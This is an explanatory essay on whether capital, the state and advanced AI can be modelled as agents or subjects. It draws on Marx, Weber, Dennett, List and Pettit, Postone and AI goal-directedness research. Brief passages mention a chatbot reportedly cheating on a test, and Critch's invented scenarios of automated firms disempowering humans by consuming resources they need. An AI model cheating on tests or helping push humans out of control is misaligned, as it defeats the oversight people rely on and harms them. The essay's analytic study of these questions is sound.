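# Capital, the State and Advanced AI as Agents: Tendencies, Unexpected Outcomes and Human Control

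## The claim in plain terms

People made capital, the state and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but often talk about them as if they acted by themselves. Newspapers report that markets demanded a rate cut, that Washington has made up its mind, or that a chatbot tried to cheat on a test. Philosophers and social scientists have argued for well over a century about how literally to take such talk about states and markets, and the same question now arises for AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued in a 2022 paper that machines, bureaucracies and markets are all artificial intelligences, because people invented them to process more information, and faster, than any individual can. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the paper. The political theorist David Runciman has drawn a similar comparison between states and AI.

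One position in this argument concedes a good deal to those who speak of agents and then refuses their conclusion. Capital, the state and advanced AI do have tendencies of their own, it grants, and one may model them as agents. But their actual history keeps departing from those tendencies, they remain human products that humans can control, and they have no special power over the future. That packs four claims together, and somebody who finds the whole persuasive may have evidence for only one or two of them:

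1. The agency claim: one can model capital, the state and advanced AI as agents or as subjects.
2. The departure claim: their histories depart from their own tendencies.
3. The control claim: they are not alien powers beyond human control.
4. The future claim: they have no special power over what comes next.

### The terms

Capital is wealth that somebody advances to get more wealth back, and also the social system organised around doing so. One of Karl Marx's draft manuscripts, *Transformation of Money into Capital*, contrasts two sequences. In C–M–C, a person sells a commodity for money and uses the money to buy a different commodity that they want, as when a farmer sells eggs and buys shoes. In M–C–M, somebody buys in order to sell, so the sequence begins and ends with money. Since sums of money differ only in size, this makes sense only if the final sum is larger. A café owner who buys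 coffee beans to sell at a profit is advancing capital, but a customer who buys the same beans for her kitchen is not. Trade is ancient, but Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, dates the modern history of capital only from the world market of the 16th century.

The state is the organisation that claims final authority over a territory, taxes it and makes binding rules for it. A speed limit, for example, binds even a driver who never agreed to it and is only passing through. Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* defines the state by its successful claim to a monopoly of legitimate physical force within its territory. Weber adds that sociologists can define the state only by this means, not by its ends. This is a small difficulty for the agency claim, because an agent needs goals and Weber's definition doesn't specify any.

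Advanced AI covers both AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision and the hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do most human cognitive work. A simple chatbot can answer a question about trains to Vienna, while a more advanced system given the whole trip to arrange compares the trains, books one and pays. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a decades-long effort to build artificial agents that perform complex or costly tasks on people's behalf. It uses "agent" in the legal and commercial sense of someone who acts for someone else, as an estate agent does for a seller.

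The agency claim needs a different sense of "agent", meaning a system that has goals and information about its surroundings and adjusts its actions to reach those goals. A dog that wants to get to the park, finds the gate shut and goes round by the hedge is an agent in this sense, though it works for nobody. A subject, in the tradition of Hegel and Marx, is something that maintains and develops itself through its own activity, and it need not be conscious. A tree is an example, because it closes its wounds and grows new wood from what its leaves and roots take in. Something can be an agent without being a subject, as a chess program is when it pursues a goal but does nothing to keep itself in existence.

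A tendency is the direction a system's own workings would move it if nothing counteracted them. Hot coffee tends towards room temperature, even on a hotplate that keeps it hot. This makes the departure claim easy to state but hard to test, because anyone can defend a supposed tendency by saying that something must have counteracted it. Testing the claim fairly requires establishing the tendency from the system's workings before looking at the outcome.

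Finally, an alien power is something people create through their own activity that confronts them as an independent force they do not control. For example, every driver in a traffic jam helps to cause it and wants it gone, but none of them can end it.

### The power that thwarts its makers

Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels give the classic account of such a power in *The German Ideology*, written in the mid-1840s. They tried to publish the manuscript but succeeded with only one chapter. Marx said in 1859 that they had left it to the mice willingly enough because they had clarified their own ideas.

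The argument starts from the division of labour, which gives each person one exclusive occupation (hunter, fisherman, herdsman) that he cannot leave without losing his livelihood. People then depend on each other and so have a common interest, but each still pursues his own. Nobody agreed to this division, which arose "naturally", as Marx puts it. Working together multiplies what people can produce, yet they do not recognise this combined power as their own. In these conditions "man's own deed becomes an alien power opposed to him", and the arrangement hardens into something "thwarting our expectations, bringing to naught our calculations". The largest example is the world market. Trade is only people exchanging products, yet supply and demand make some people rich, ruin others, and even raise and overthrow empires. A marginal note extends the account to the state, which takes on an independent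 form because of the same conflict between individual and common interests.

Readers of Marx have long disagreed about whether such a power is really independent or only looks that way, and both sides can quote him. He writes that the social power "appears" to individuals as a force outside them, and in the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, that a relation between individuals "appears" in money as a metal or a stone. György Lukács built on passages of this kind in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923), which *Revisiting Marx's Concept of Alienation* credits with the rediscovery of the whole theory. Lukács wrote of a "phantom objectivity" that conceals a relation between people. On that reading, the critic's task is to reveal this relation.

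Pepperell (2018), in *Beyond Reification*, argues that this gets Marx wrong. Her text is the later *Capital*, but the point still applies. People pursuing various practical aims unintentionally generate a form of interdependence that really is impersonal. It does not rest on shared belief, as religion does, so a baker who understands that the price of flour is a social product still has to pay it. Berman (1963) quotes a similar line from *Capital*, about exchange developing a network of social relations "entirely beyond the control of the actors". Pepperell does not think this power is permanent, because people could separate the many practices that generate it and combine them differently.

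Her reading also fits the earlier manuscript better. Marx spends its opening pages mocking the Young Hegelians, German philosophers who thought people's chains were products of consciousness and that a change of consciousness would remove them. If the alien power were only an appearance, it would be one of those chains. The word "appears" can be taken more narrowly, to mean that people are mistaken only about where the power comes from. They treat it as something like fate, when it is their own cooperation, but they are right that they do not control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alienation* shows why the difference matters. Hegel thought modern institutions were already a home for the people living in them, who only had to recognize this, while Marx thought the institutions themselves had to be abolished.

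Marx therefore supports only one reading of the control claim. "Not beyond human control" may mean that people control these systems now, or that they could come to. Marx denied that people controlled the market but held that one day they would, through a communist revolution that the dominant peoples would have to make "all at once". He called this outcome "just as empirically established" as the market's power over people, which is odd because the revolution had not happened.

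### Three rival positions

Some writers hold that these systems are autonomous powers. *How Humans Are In A Threesome With Capital* takes Marx's phrase literally and argues that capital is another species, a living form of artificial life, and that people have been living under AI for hundreds of years. Its support for this is that workers reproduce capital and capital reproduces workers. Mutual dependence isn't enough to make capital a species, since a town and its only factory depend on each other in the same way. *Capital as Artificial Intelligence* (2024) starts from a more interesting idea, taken from the philosopher Nick Land. Every purchase puts a price on something, so a money economy is already doing arithmetic about itself before any economist studies it. *All That Is Human Will Evaporate* reviews a book with a related thesis, that capitalism is a self-improving technology growing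 steadily more independent of human society. The reviewer finds some real tendencies in the book but doubts that humanity has become redundant. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes a similar argument about the state, that governments, including authoritarian ones, have brought in a technology that now leaves them with a lesser role.

Others deny that such agents exist and hold that there are only people and the rules they follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* traces the doctrine to Weber. He accepted everyday talk of states making plans, but wanted sociologists to treat states and corporations as the outcome and organisation of particular people's acts, because only people act from beliefs and intentions that an observer can understand. J.W.N. Watkins later brought this rule of method closer to a claim about what exists, with individual people as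 the ultimate constituents of the social world. In *Against Agents & Alienation*, Ramsahoye applies the idea to current writing that pictures the state as a Leviathan or destructive competition as a demon called Moloch. He argues that no such agents exist and that the imagery estranges people from systems they themselves produce. *The Third Artificial Intelligence* likewise says that AI, markets and states have no wants, and that what matters is who designs them and for what purpose. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi hold a related view, treating large AI models as a social technology comparable to markets and bureaucracies.

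The denial conflicts with an older rule from Émile Durkheim, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, that the cause of a social fact should be sought among earlier social facts, not in individual minds. The denial also cannot settle whether AI systems are agents. Weber's 1922 rule of method stopped at persons on the grounds that nothing else has intentions, but whether an AI system has them is in dispute.

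The four claims belong to a position between these two: the systems are real but limited agents, and people can change their course. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats organised groups and AI systems as two examples of a similar phenomenon and gives two grounds for calling either an agent. On the interpretivist ground, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, something is an agent if treating it as one makes good sense of its behaviour, as when economists model a firm as a profit-maximiser. The functionalist ground is more demanding, because something inside the group or system, whether staff and committees or circuits, has to play the role that beliefs and desires play. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) requires less than either. People came to treat corporations and states as actors because others were already negotiating with them and regulating them, without having to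 suppose that a corporation has a soul.

*All Watched Over* (2026) holds that people, institutions and legislators can change course by choosing how to trade efficiency against safety and individual autonomy. To the objection that market forces will drive people to hand control to AI anyway, it replies that the economy is ultimately about what humans value. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because people acting on what they value can still produce an outcome none of them wants, as drivers trying to get home produce a traffic jam.

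The three positions lead to different expectations. If the systems are autonomous powers, deliberate attempts to redirect them should mostly fail or end up serving them. If there are only people and rules, treating the systems as agents should explain nothing that a full account of the people and rules doesn't. The middle position holds only if treating the systems as agents helps us understand them and people have in some cases redirected them.

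### Why one part can fail without the others

Two things can both be agents and still differ greatly in how far people can control them. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats the corporation as the standard example of a collective, non-human legal agent and puts states in the same category. A corporation owns property, signs contracts and goes to court in its own name, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that legal responsibility stays tied to identifiable humans, who suffer if the corporation breaks the law. The threat of punishment is therefore a way to control the corporation. It does not work on AI systems, because they have no body or feelings for punishment to act on. Another difference, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), is that one can trace a corporation's decisions back to people, whereas an AI system's actions may be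 opaque even to those who built it.

Things that are not agents vary just as much in how easily people can control them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* observes that even the strongest state cannot shield itself from a market crash once it has joined the global economy. Nor can an autocrat stop the wind from carrying pollution across his border. We need not suppose that the crash or the pollution has goals. The entry on methodological individualism retells Friedrich Hayek's example of a path that forms in a wood without anyone planning it. One walker picks the easiest way through and flattens the undergrowth a little, which makes the same route slightly easier for the next. Hayek meant the example to teach planners modesty, but the landowner can close the path in an afternoon with a fence.

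Evidence for the departure claim supports the control claim only where somebody brought the departure about on purpose. When a drought wipes out an investment, capital departs from its tendency, but nobody intended it. A government may also be fully able to check a tendency but let it continue because it favors the result, so the absence of a departure doesn't show a lack of control.

The claim about the future also needs its own evidence, which can be hard to interpret. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) notes that the landed aristocracy held the major capital stock of the day when the Industrial Revolution began, but was a minor player or irrelevant by the end, in many countries without violence. The essay adds that the countries where aristocrats kept power tended to be those that never fully industrialised, and that others outcompeted them. So although the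 aristocracy's power in one period evidently did not secure its power in the next, it is much less clear that capital lost its control over the future.

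## What it takes to count as an agent or a subject

Whether capital, the state or an AI system counts as an agent depends on the test used. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, and a system can pass one but fail another. The tests require quite different evidence: a record of successful predictions, the minutes of a committee, an experiment, or a history of how the system maintains itself.

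### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) compares with its own view. From the physical stance, one uses physics to predict that a dropped alarm clock will fall. From the design stance, one predicts that the clock will ring at seven because people built it to do so, without examining its mechanism. From the intentional stance, one works out what a system believes and wants, and predicts that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. For Dennett, a system is an agent if the intentional stance predicts its behavior better than the other stances do.

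His essay *True Believers* illustrates this with a Martian who knows physics perfectly. The Martian and an Earthling watch a woman answer the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people in it, one of them holding a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by tracking every particle along whichever route the car takes, and finds the Earthling's success miraculous. *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett's conclusion that such patterns impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor". This suits the agency claim because it allows for a pattern that usually, but not always, prevails.

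The evidence has to come from predictions made in advance, because in hindsight any behaviour fits some goal. One could say that a rock wants to roll downhill or, as Abel and colleagues suggest, to convince everybody that it is a rock. Neither description adds anything, because gravity already predicts where the rock will go.

Thermostats are harder to exclude, and Dennett was willing to treat them as very simple cases. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition", under which we may attribute beliefs and desires only when doing so unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A thermostat fails this condition because the same mechanism explains each time it turns on the heating. But a dog that wants its dinner may whine at one person, paw at a cupboard and steal from a table, and only its desire for dinner connects these actions.

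*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number. Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes to the side with cheese 80% of the time. Two observers predict its moves, and each is scored by the average natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the direction it took. The first knows nothing about its goals, gives each direction 50%, and scores −0.69. The second assumes that the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes, gives the cheese side 80%, and scores −0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, the maximum with two options. So would one that always went the other way, because it is just as predictable.

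In one experiment, they put a simulated agent in a small grid and enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The agent's goal-directedness towards the target fell as the target grew, because a system could reach an easy goal by accident. Similarly, in a market, if "capital seeks to grow" covers almost anything a firm might do, then seeing firms do it is poor evidence of a goal.

### Groups that disagree with their members

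*Group Agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) requires more structure: an agent must have some representation of how things are, some motivation about how they should be, and the capacity to act on both. A group meets these conditions only if it can form consistent judgements, which is surprisingly difficult for a group that votes.

Suppose the three directors of a café company are deciding whether to open a second shop. They agree to open it only if there is enough demand (P) and they can afford it (Q).

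| | Enough demand? (P) | Affordable? (Q) | Open it? (P and Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carmen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. Two of the three directors think there is demand, two think the company can afford the shop, and two deny that both are true. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Pettit gives a courtroom version in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, where a retrial requires either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds the first, another finds the second, and the third finds neither. A majority therefore favours a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it. *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* extends the problem to expert panels.

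Changing the voting rule won't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that, for connected questions like these, no voting rule can do all of the following: accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, give members equal weight, treat every question in the same way, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. The café directors could vote only on demand and affordability and deduce from the results whether to open the shop, but they would then open a shop that two of them oppose. If they voted only on the shop, they would reject it, and to stay consistent they would have to deny either that there is demand or that they can afford it, although a majority believes each. In both cases the board holds at least one view that most of its members reject, so it can't simply adopt the majority view on every question.

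List and Pettit think this makes the board a separate agent. This involves nothing mysterious, because the votes and the procedure together still determine the board's view. But you can't work out whether the board will open the shop just from knowing how many directors favour it, and what the company does next follows from the board's view.

Lars Moen accepts that majorities can be inconsistent but disputes that we need group agents to explain what groups do. One reason for doubt is that members know the procedure and can exploit it. Ben thinks there is demand, but he doesn't want the shop. If the board votes only on demand and affordability, he can defeat the motion by falsely voting no on demand. The minutes then record that there is too little demand, which two of the three directors don't believe. Someone who treats this as the board's own reasoning will miss that Ben's false vote caused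 the result. But the company's bank and staff must still deal with what the minutes record, so treating the board as an agent may help to explain what follows a decision while obscuring how the decision was made.

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* looks for evidence of group agency in how later courts treat the US Supreme Court's reasoning. When the Court faces a discursive dilemma, it may state premises that only a minority of the justices support. If later courts give these premises as much weight as reasons that a majority supported, this suggests that the Court has a mind of its own. If they give the majority's reasons more weight, its mind reduces to those of its members.

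List and Pettit's test requires a procedure for finding and removing contradictions. Many companies and ministries have one, but capital as a whole doesn't, because nothing requires investors who expect prices to rise to reach agreement with those who expect them to fall. The state is a harder case because some theorists deny that it is a single entity.

### Systems that change course

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that blocks a pipe only because it happens to be just the right size. The rock would not change if somebody widened the pipe, whereas a firm would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

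The main example is a mouse on ice. It can go left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse gets it 70% of the time if it chooses right and 30% if it chooses left. The experimenter then puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to left, the location of the cheese was among its reasons for acting. The experimenter can also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slips, in which case a mouse that wants cheese should choose the side where the cheese is less likely to be.

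This test requires an intervention that the system has a chance to find out about, so watching a mouse eat cheese isn't enough. If a heater starts to cool the room, a thermostat will carry on as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. Kenton and colleagues say the same of many AI systems that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts but the finished system, which no longer learns, generally doesn't. A language model that reads the results of its actions as it works may be different, because it can change its approach during a task.

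*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of this definition, which it calls "functional agency", and notes that AI researchers generally require much less for something to count as an agent than people who study human behaviour do.

For capital and the state, the main difficulty is that an experiment can show adaptation without showing who adapted. When England taxed houses by their number of windows, owners bricked some of them up. The owners' wish to save money explains this, though one could also say that the housing market adapted. Kenton and colleagues have a similar problem when a person and a robot share one goal. Their method identifies a single agent that makes all the decisions, which they list as an error. So the method can't settle List and Pettit's dispute with their critics.

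The answer also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model. Abel and colleagues argue that agency in general depends on such choices. We have to choose where the agent ends (for example, whether it includes the stick in a person's hand), what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They conclude that a system is an agent only relative to a frame made up of these choices, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. This need not prevent us from assessing agency, since speed is also relative to a frame and we can measure it once we specify the frame.

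### How hard a system tries

A system may have a goal and fail to reach it because it lacks the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (full-capability score − random score)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 14 cm on average, the model's towers average 16 cm, and it could have averaged 18 cm by using its skills fully. The model beat random picking by 2 cm out of a possible 4 cm, so its goal-directedness is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, even if a more skilled builder would have done better, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

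To find the full-capability score, they tested each skill separately, for example by asking a model only to estimate the height of one block from imprecise measurements. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. The models often stopped measuring too early when measuring was only the first step of a larger job, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat. The formula measures how hard a system works at a goal someone else set, so a high score wouldn't show that the system has goals of its own.

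Behaviour can also mislead us about a system's goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, find its way through grids. Where a locked door blocked the route, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. We can't tell from counting moves whether collecting keys was a second goal or just a distraction.

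The researchers therefore also trained probes, small programs that read information from a model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the model was and where its goal was. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, so a wrong turn may come from a poor map rather than the lack of a goal. The nearest equivalent for a ministry is reading its files.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that goal-directedness can be judged objectively. It is hard to tell a player who wants to win a tennis match from one who wants to win it in under an hour, and one can always divide a goal more finely. Their other objection, which matters more for firms and states, is that competing agents have to predict each other, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. Two mice after the same cheese, for example, must each guess what the other will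 do, including whether it is bluffing. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a model fits a system. This conclusion is compatible with Dennett's test, because he claims little more than a good fit. It is a bigger problem for anyone who insists that capital really wants growth and not profit, since the two goals would usually predict the same behaviour.

### The subject, and history without one

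The tests so far all look for goals, but to count as a subject, a thing has to maintain and develop itself. Hegel wrote in the preface to the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that we must grasp the truth as subject as well as substance. He meant, roughly, that what is real is a movement that produces itself. A monastery illustrates this on a small scale. The monks recruit novices, teach them the rule and feed everyone from the monastery's land, so after a century the monastery is still there, though all the original monks are gone. A sandcastle isn't a subject, because somebody has to rebuild it after every tide.

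Showing that something is a subject requires showing that its own activity produces what it needs to continue. Evidence that it pursues a goal isn't enough. Evidence that it survives isn't enough either, because something else may be sustaining it. Marx applied this idea in *Capital* when he called value an "automatic subject".

Hegel applied the idea to history as a whole. Caesar fought to save his own position against his rivals, and by winning he ended the Roman Republic, which Hegel considered a necessary step. Hegel thought such people follow their passions and advance a purpose they don't know. The worry is that one can always read such a purpose into past events.

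In writings of the late 1960s and early 1970s, the French Marxist Louis Althusser called history a process without a subject or goals. He credited Hegel with the idea of a process that no human being authors, but rejected the idea that the process has a purpose. On his account, people are active in history as holders of roles that social relations create, such as employer, worker or official. Confusingly, he calls these people "agents". In his view, neither capital nor humanity is the author of the result. This counts against writers who treat capital as an autonomous power, but it is also a problem for the control claim, because humanity can't take charge of history if it is not the kind of thing that acts.

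The historian E. P. Thompson attacked Althusser in *The Poverty of Theory* (1978) for leaving no room for people's experience and how they act on it. Thompson's own history of the English working class had described workers as helping to make their class. Althusser never denied that people act, so the disagreement is largely about whether it matters who fills the roles. One can investigate this case by case, by asking whether different people in the same positions would have produced the same result.

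### The same outcome from different actors

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, describes processes whose outcomes are robust and "agent-agnostic", meaning that they largely don't depend on who does what. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but who is at the front changes along the way. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave it.

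Critch then tells several versions of a story in which companies automate themselves until they no longer need people. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another, and in both the companies eventually use up resources that humans need to survive. In every version, competitive pressure rewards whoever produces faster. The stories are invented, so they explain the concept but don't show that competition will work this way. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and posts as tkgilbert, emphasizes roles such as producer and consumer, and whether there are monopolies, regulation and unions. He thinks these can explain an outcome better than the choices of particular firms. His view is close to Althusser's, but it doesn't include Althusser's argument with Hegel.

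Critch advises against calling such processes agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it's worth, and there is good reason to agree. A ball released anywhere inside a bowl will end up at the bottom, but nobody thinks it is trying to get there. The walkers do better on Kenton's test, since they would turn round if they heard that the restaurant had closed. But each of them wants dinner, which already explains why the group turns. To show that a process is an agent in its own right, we would need to show that it adapts in ways that the goals of the people in it don't explain.

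### The map and the territory

Ramsahoye has a more general objection to calling large systems agents. He grants that images such as Leviathan and Moloch are useful for thinking about things too big for us to picture. But people who use them easily confuse the image with the thing it represents, and then treat the image as a cause of events and as more real than the human beings who act. He also worries that people help bring these agents into existence by believing in them.

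Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a reply. A centre of gravity is not a piece of matter, but engineers need it to work out whether a lorry will tip over on a bend. Dennett contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. We should take an abstract object seriously if it helps us explain things. By that test, saying "the company wants to enter the Polish market" may be as legitimate as talking about a centre of gravity. Calling competition Moloch is less legitimate if it doesn't help us predict anything that we couldn't have predicted by calling it competition.

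This reply justifies attributing only as much agency as the predictions support. Treating a state as an agent may help to predict its foreign policy, but that doesn't show that the state has feelings or that nobody can stop it. The reply also doesn't remove Ramsahoye's other worry, since a model may predict well because people believe it. If everyone is sure that the markets will punish a government for borrowing more, investors will sell its bonds when it borrows, each expecting the others to sell. The prediction then comes true, but it might not have if fewer people had believed it.

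## How capital gets a direction of its own

A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. Marx uses this example in *The General Formula for Capital* to show why such trade has no natural end. A peasant who sells corn to buy clothes can stop once he has the clothes. The merchant ends up with more money, which he can use to trade again, and if it was worth turning £100 into £110, it is worth turning £110 into £121. If he spends the money on himself, it stops being capital, and if he locks it in a chest, it earns nothing.

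So a person who wants more money for its own sake has no reason to stop accumulating it. This doesn't show that anyone has to want it, and Marx states that step only as a conditional. The rest of the explanation has to come from production and competition.

### Round the circuit

The merchant may have gained £10 only because somebody else lost it, by selling too cheaply or buying too dear. For a whole society's capital to grow, something has to happen between the purchase and the sale. Marx's fuller formula is M–C…P…C′–M′. The dots mark the interval in which buying and selling stop and production (P) takes place, and the prime marks a larger value. In *The Three Formulas of the Circuit*, a chapter in the second volume of *Capital*, he follows a spinning mill through it:

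1. The owner spends £422 on labour and on cotton, coal and other means of production.
2. The workers turn the cotton into 10,000 pounds of yarn, worth £500.
3. The owner sells the yarn. The first 8,440 pounds bring back his £422, and the remaining 1,560 pounds bring in another £78.
4. He buys more cotton, coal and labour, and the mill goes round again. If he puts some of the £78 in as well, the next round is bigger.

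Marx attributes the £78 to the workers, who add more value than the owner pays them in wages. This explanation depends on his labour theory of value, and Degen (2026) acknowledges in *Mind Control Without Controller* that the theory remains controversial among economists. But one can accept Marx's description of the circuit without the theory, because the owner receives the £78 as money he can reinvest, wherever it came from.

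A real mill starts new batches before earlier ones have sold. While last week's yarn is at market, this week's cotton is on the machines, and the mill is buying coal with the takings from an earlier batch. Its capital therefore exists as money, materials and finished goods at once. Because the batches overlap, a problem with one can also spread to the others. If the yarn doesn't sell, the mill has no money for cotton, later batches pile up behind the unsold one, and eventually the machines stop.

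### The automatic subject

The owner's £422 turns into cotton and wages, then yarn, then money, and he records it in his books throughout as a single sum that has grown. Marx concludes that value is the subject of this process, because it changes form but keeps its identity and adds to itself. He calls it an "automatic subject" because its growth seems to be part of the movement and to need no push from outside. The English edition of 1887 translates the phrase as "automatically active character".

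The economist Samuel Bailey objected to this way of thinking in 1825. He argued that value is only a relation between goods that people can exchange for one another now, so comparing values from different times makes no sense. Marx replied that capital depends on this comparison. The mill has made a profit only if £500 today is more than the £422 the owner laid out before. He added that those who call the independence of value a mere abstraction forget that industry carries out this abstraction in practice.

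Marx has the stronger argument in this exchange, since people do open and close mills because of such comparisons. But people make the comparisons and act on them. Marx also takes violent price swings, which ruin individual owners despite their calculations, as further proof that value moves independently. But storms also ruin shipowners despite their calculations, and we don't conclude from this that storms maintain themselves. The price swings prove only that no single owner controls value.

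It is unclear how literally Marx meant the phrase. In the same chapter he writes that value has acquired an "occult quality" and lays golden eggs, which sounds like mockery. He ends the chapter by saying that M–C–M′ is how capital appears to someone looking only at buying and selling.

Marx calls the owner "capital personified", but only in so far as the owner's sole motive is to get ever more wealth. Such an owner resembles a miser, except that he is cleverer and keeps putting his money back into circulation. Few people fill this role completely. In a later chapter of *Capital*, Marx draws on a Dr Aikin's description of Manchester, published in 1795. The early manufacturers met at a public house and never spent more than sixpence on punch and a penny on tobacco in an evening. Not until 1758 was anyone in business seen with his own carriage, but by the end of the century luxury was common.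 Some display even became a business necessity, because an owner who looked rich could borrow more easily.

Marx describes the division of profit between spending and reinvestment as the owner's "deliberate act". This is hard to reconcile with the idea of capital as an automatic subject. If every owner can choose to spend their profit on carriages, we need to explain why capital as a whole keeps growing.

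### How competition supplies the drive

Suppose two owners, Dora and Emil, each start with 100 and earn 10% a year. Dora reinvests all her profit, so her capital grows by 10% a year. Emil reinvests half and lives on the rest, so his grows by 5%. After 30 years she has 100 × 1.10³⁰, or about 1,745, and he has 100 × 1.05³⁰, or about 432.

| Year | Dora | Emil | Dora's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
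| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 259 | 163 | 61% |
| 20 | 673 | 265 | 72% |
| 30 | 1,745 | 432 | 80% |

Together, the two owners reinvest 75% of their profits at the start and about 90% by the end. Neither has changed the share they reinvest, but the total rises because most of the capital now belongs to the one who reinvests more. An observer who saw only the totals might think that capital had developed a stronger tendency to grow.

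Nobody has forced Emil to do anything yet. He has more than four times what he began with and has spent another 332 along the way. Now suppose a machine that halves the cost of production goes on sale for 500. Dora has enough capital to buy it after 17 years, but Emil doesn't until year 33. Once she has it, she can sell below his costs, and he may go bankrupt before he can buy one. Competition therefore forces him to reinvest more just to keep what he has. This is what Marx means when he writes that owners feel the laws of capitalist production as "external coercive laws". Emil still chooses how much to reinvest, but if he reinvests too little, he may soon lose his capital.

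Nesbitt's *From the Moving Contradiction to the Automatic Subject* explains what the social theorist Moishe Postone called the "treadmill dynamic". The first firm to adopt a better technique can produce for less than the going price and keep the difference. Its rivals must copy the technique or close. Once they have all copied it, the faster pace is normal, the extra profit is gone, and each firm needs another improvement to get ahead. Nobody has to intend this. An owner who wants to shorten his workers' day may be unable to afford it unless his competitors do the same, which is one reason Britain's Factory Acts bound all the competitors at once.

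The arithmetic assumes that both owners earn the same 10% for 30 years, but Marx expected the rate of profit to fall. It also leaves out loans, taxes and heirs who overspend. Emil might borrow 500 from a bank, and if he had a patent that kept rivals out, he could spend as he liked. So the pressure to accumulate varies with the strength of competition. This helps test the departure claim, because one can measure how competitive an industry is without first looking at how fast its firms grew.

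### Postone's blind subject

Postone (2003), in *Lukács and the Dialectical Critique of Capitalism*, takes the phrase "automatic subject" literally. For Hegel, the subject of history was *Geist*, or spirit. Lukács replaced *Geist* with the working class, arguing that workers make the social world through their labour and would realise themselves as its makers by overthrowing capitalism. Postone replies that for the mature Marx, the subject is capital. In his reading, Marx uses Hegel's vocabulary to describe value as a self-moving substance that is the subject of its own process.

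As a subject, Postone's capital differs from Hegel's spirit, which runs through all of history and comes to know itself. Capital exists only in capitalism, and it is "blind", with no consciousness of its own. It consists of social relations rather than a group of people. People maintain these relations through what they do every day, but the relations develop in a direction that doesn't depend on anyone's will. Postone adds that other societies had no single logic of development. He thinks that if capitalist history seems to be heading somewhere, this is a sign that people in it are not free.

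This reverses the usual politics of the subject, because Postone wants to abolish the subject of history, whereas Lukács wanted it to succeed. In a passage that Autonomies (2018) printed after his death, Postone writes that overcoming the historical Subject would allow people to become the subjects of their own social practices for the first time. So one can believe that capital is a subject in the fullest sense and that people could still be rid of it.

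Much of Postone's case is a reading of Marx's text, and such a reading can't by itself show that capital has the properties Marx gave it. The treadmill is better evidence, because anyone can check whether firms in a given industry had to match each other's improvements. But firms that want to survive and customers who want low prices are enough to explain the treadmill. Calling the result a subject adds the claim that the process produces whatever it needs to continue.

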